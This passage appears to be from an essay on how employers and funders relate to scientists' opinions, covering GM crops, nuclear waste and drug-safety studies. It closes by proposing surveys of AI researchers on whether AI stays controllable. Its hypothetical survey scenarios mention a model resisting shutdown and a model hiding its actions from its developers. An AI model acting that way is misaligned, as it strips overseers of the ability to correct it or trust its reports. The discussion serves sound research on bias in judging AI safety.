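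Profit can't be the whole explanation, since scientists in federal organisations were among the more confident. The US government was responsible for disposing of the most dangerous waste, so some of these scientists may have wanted its disposal programme to succeed. People who thought the waste was unmanageable may also have avoided those jobs. The study rules out differences in training as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in who applied for which jobs.

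#### Genetically modified crops

Debates about genetically modified (GM) crops are also partly about control. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists. Each scientist sorted 36 statements on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Each level had a limited number of places, so the scientists had to decide which statements mattered most to them.

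The team then grouped people who had sorted the statements in similar ways, and found two main perspectives. It analysed the backgrounds of the 56 scientists who fitted one or the other. Thirty-one were cautious and stressed that nobody can predict the environmental effects of GM crops. The other 25 were favourable, and considered the crops useful and no riskier in kind than conventional ones. One of the statements was that genetic engineering gives more control and predictability over a plant's traits than conventional breeding does. Its typical position was −2 among the cautious scientists and +3 among the favourable ones.

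All 13 ecologists were cautious and all 11 employees of GM companies were favourable. But 10 of those employees were molecular biologists and none was an ecologist, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of employment. A fairer comparison is among molecular biologists, who worked in several kinds of organisation.

| Molecular biologists | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
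| GM company | 0 | 10 |
| University, with some industry funding | 1 | 5 |
| University, public funding only | 3 | 7 |
| Independent foundation, public funding only | 4 | 0 |

Of the 16 scientists with industry funding, 15 were favourable, compared with 7 of the 14 without it. Kvakkestad and colleagues found this difference statistically significant. The gap was much smaller within universities, where 5 of 6 scientists with industry funding were favourable, compared with 7 of 10 without it. If one of those six had been cautious instead, the university scientists with industry funding would have been slightly less likely to be favourable than those without it.

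Most of the contrast therefore comes from the companies and the foundation, where everyone agreed. The foundation's founders set it up to be independent of industry, and its molecular biologists all studied risks. Kvakkestad and colleagues could not tell whether these organisations recruited people who already shared their outlook or changed the outlook of those who joined.

Four plant breeders in the study worked for a company that bred crops by conventional methods, and all four were cautious about GM crops. Two others worked at universities, and both were favourable. The company's breeders may have disliked a rival technology, but Kvakkestad and colleagues suggest the difference could also be because university breeders had more contact with molecular biologists.

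Views on nanotechnology seem to differ by employer in the same direction. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports that 27% of academics but only 5% of business respondents saw it as a risk to health. The 5% is one person out of about 20, and the comparison doesn't control for discipline.

### Medical authors and the companies that pay them

Medical researchers often have to declare who pays them, so others can compare their finances directly with their published opinions. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues studied a dispute over the safety of a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. They collected articles published between March 1995 and September 1996, classified each as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked the authors about their financial ties.

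| Authors' position on the drugs | Ties to a maker of these drugs | Ties to any drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

The association is very strong, but it doesn't show that payment changed anyone's mind. A company looking for a speaker or consultant will naturally approach doctors who already like its drug. More than a third of the critics had ties to the makers and criticised the drugs anyway. The study also covers only published positions, so an author could have had private doubts.

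The percentages give the share of supporters who had ties, which is easy to misread as the share of authors with ties who were supporters. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline*, a later study, gives the second kind of figure for varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. It reports that 84% of articles with a conflict of interest were positive about the drug overall, compared with 33% of those whose authors declared none.

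A sharper test is possible when rival industries pay for research on the same question. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by its competitors reached unfavourable ones. If funding made no difference, this split would happen by chance once in 70 times. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* found a similar tendency in trials of diabetes drugs, where results were less favourable to a drug when a competitor had sponsored the trial.

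These results count against the idea that industry-funded scientists are just more optimistic about products in general, because the conclusions matched the funders' interests. But selection could still explain the results, since each industry could have chosen researchers who already agreed with it or published only the reviews it liked.

### What carries over to AI

Neil and colleagues describe the gap between toxicologists in different sectors as "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". The evidence on controlling future AI is even more ambiguous, because nobody can test a system that does not yet exist. AI researchers therefore have at least as much room as toxicologists to reach the conclusion that suits them.

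The direction of the bias in AI is harder to infer from other industries. A chemical company gains nothing by saying that its product might kill everyone, whereas leaders of AI companies have repeatedly said this about AI while raising money. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents from industry and academia gave nearly equal estimates of catastrophe. This could mean that incentives have little effect, that opposing incentives cancel out, or that few of the industry respondents owned shares in a frontier company.

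The toxicologists' two statements suggest a better way to survey AI researchers. A survey could first ask whether tests in artificial scenarios reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. It could then tell a random half of respondents that such a test had caught a model resisting shutdown, tell the other half that the test had found no resistance, and ask how much they trusted the result. If owning shares biases company staff towards confidence that AI is controllable, they should trust the reassuring result more than the alarming one. Alignment researchers who depend on worried funders should trust the alarming result more. People who chose jobs to suit their beliefs might also answer this way, so the survey would also have to compare staff with larger and smaller shareholdings.

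An older experiment shows how to isolate the effect of loyalty to an employer. For *The Interplay of Science, Values, and Experiences Among Scientists (1992)*, interviewers telephoned 1,461 epidemiologists, toxicologists, physicians and other scientists and read them a description of the evidence on dioxin, radon or tobacco smoke. Only half heard the name of the substance. An AI version could describe a model that had hidden its actions from its developers, and name the respondent's own employer as the developer for half of the respondents and a rival for the rest. Random assignment would give the two groups similar prior beliefs and experience. If staff, answering anonymously, judged the same incident less serious when it happened at their own company, neither selection nor exposure to different evidence could easily explain the difference.
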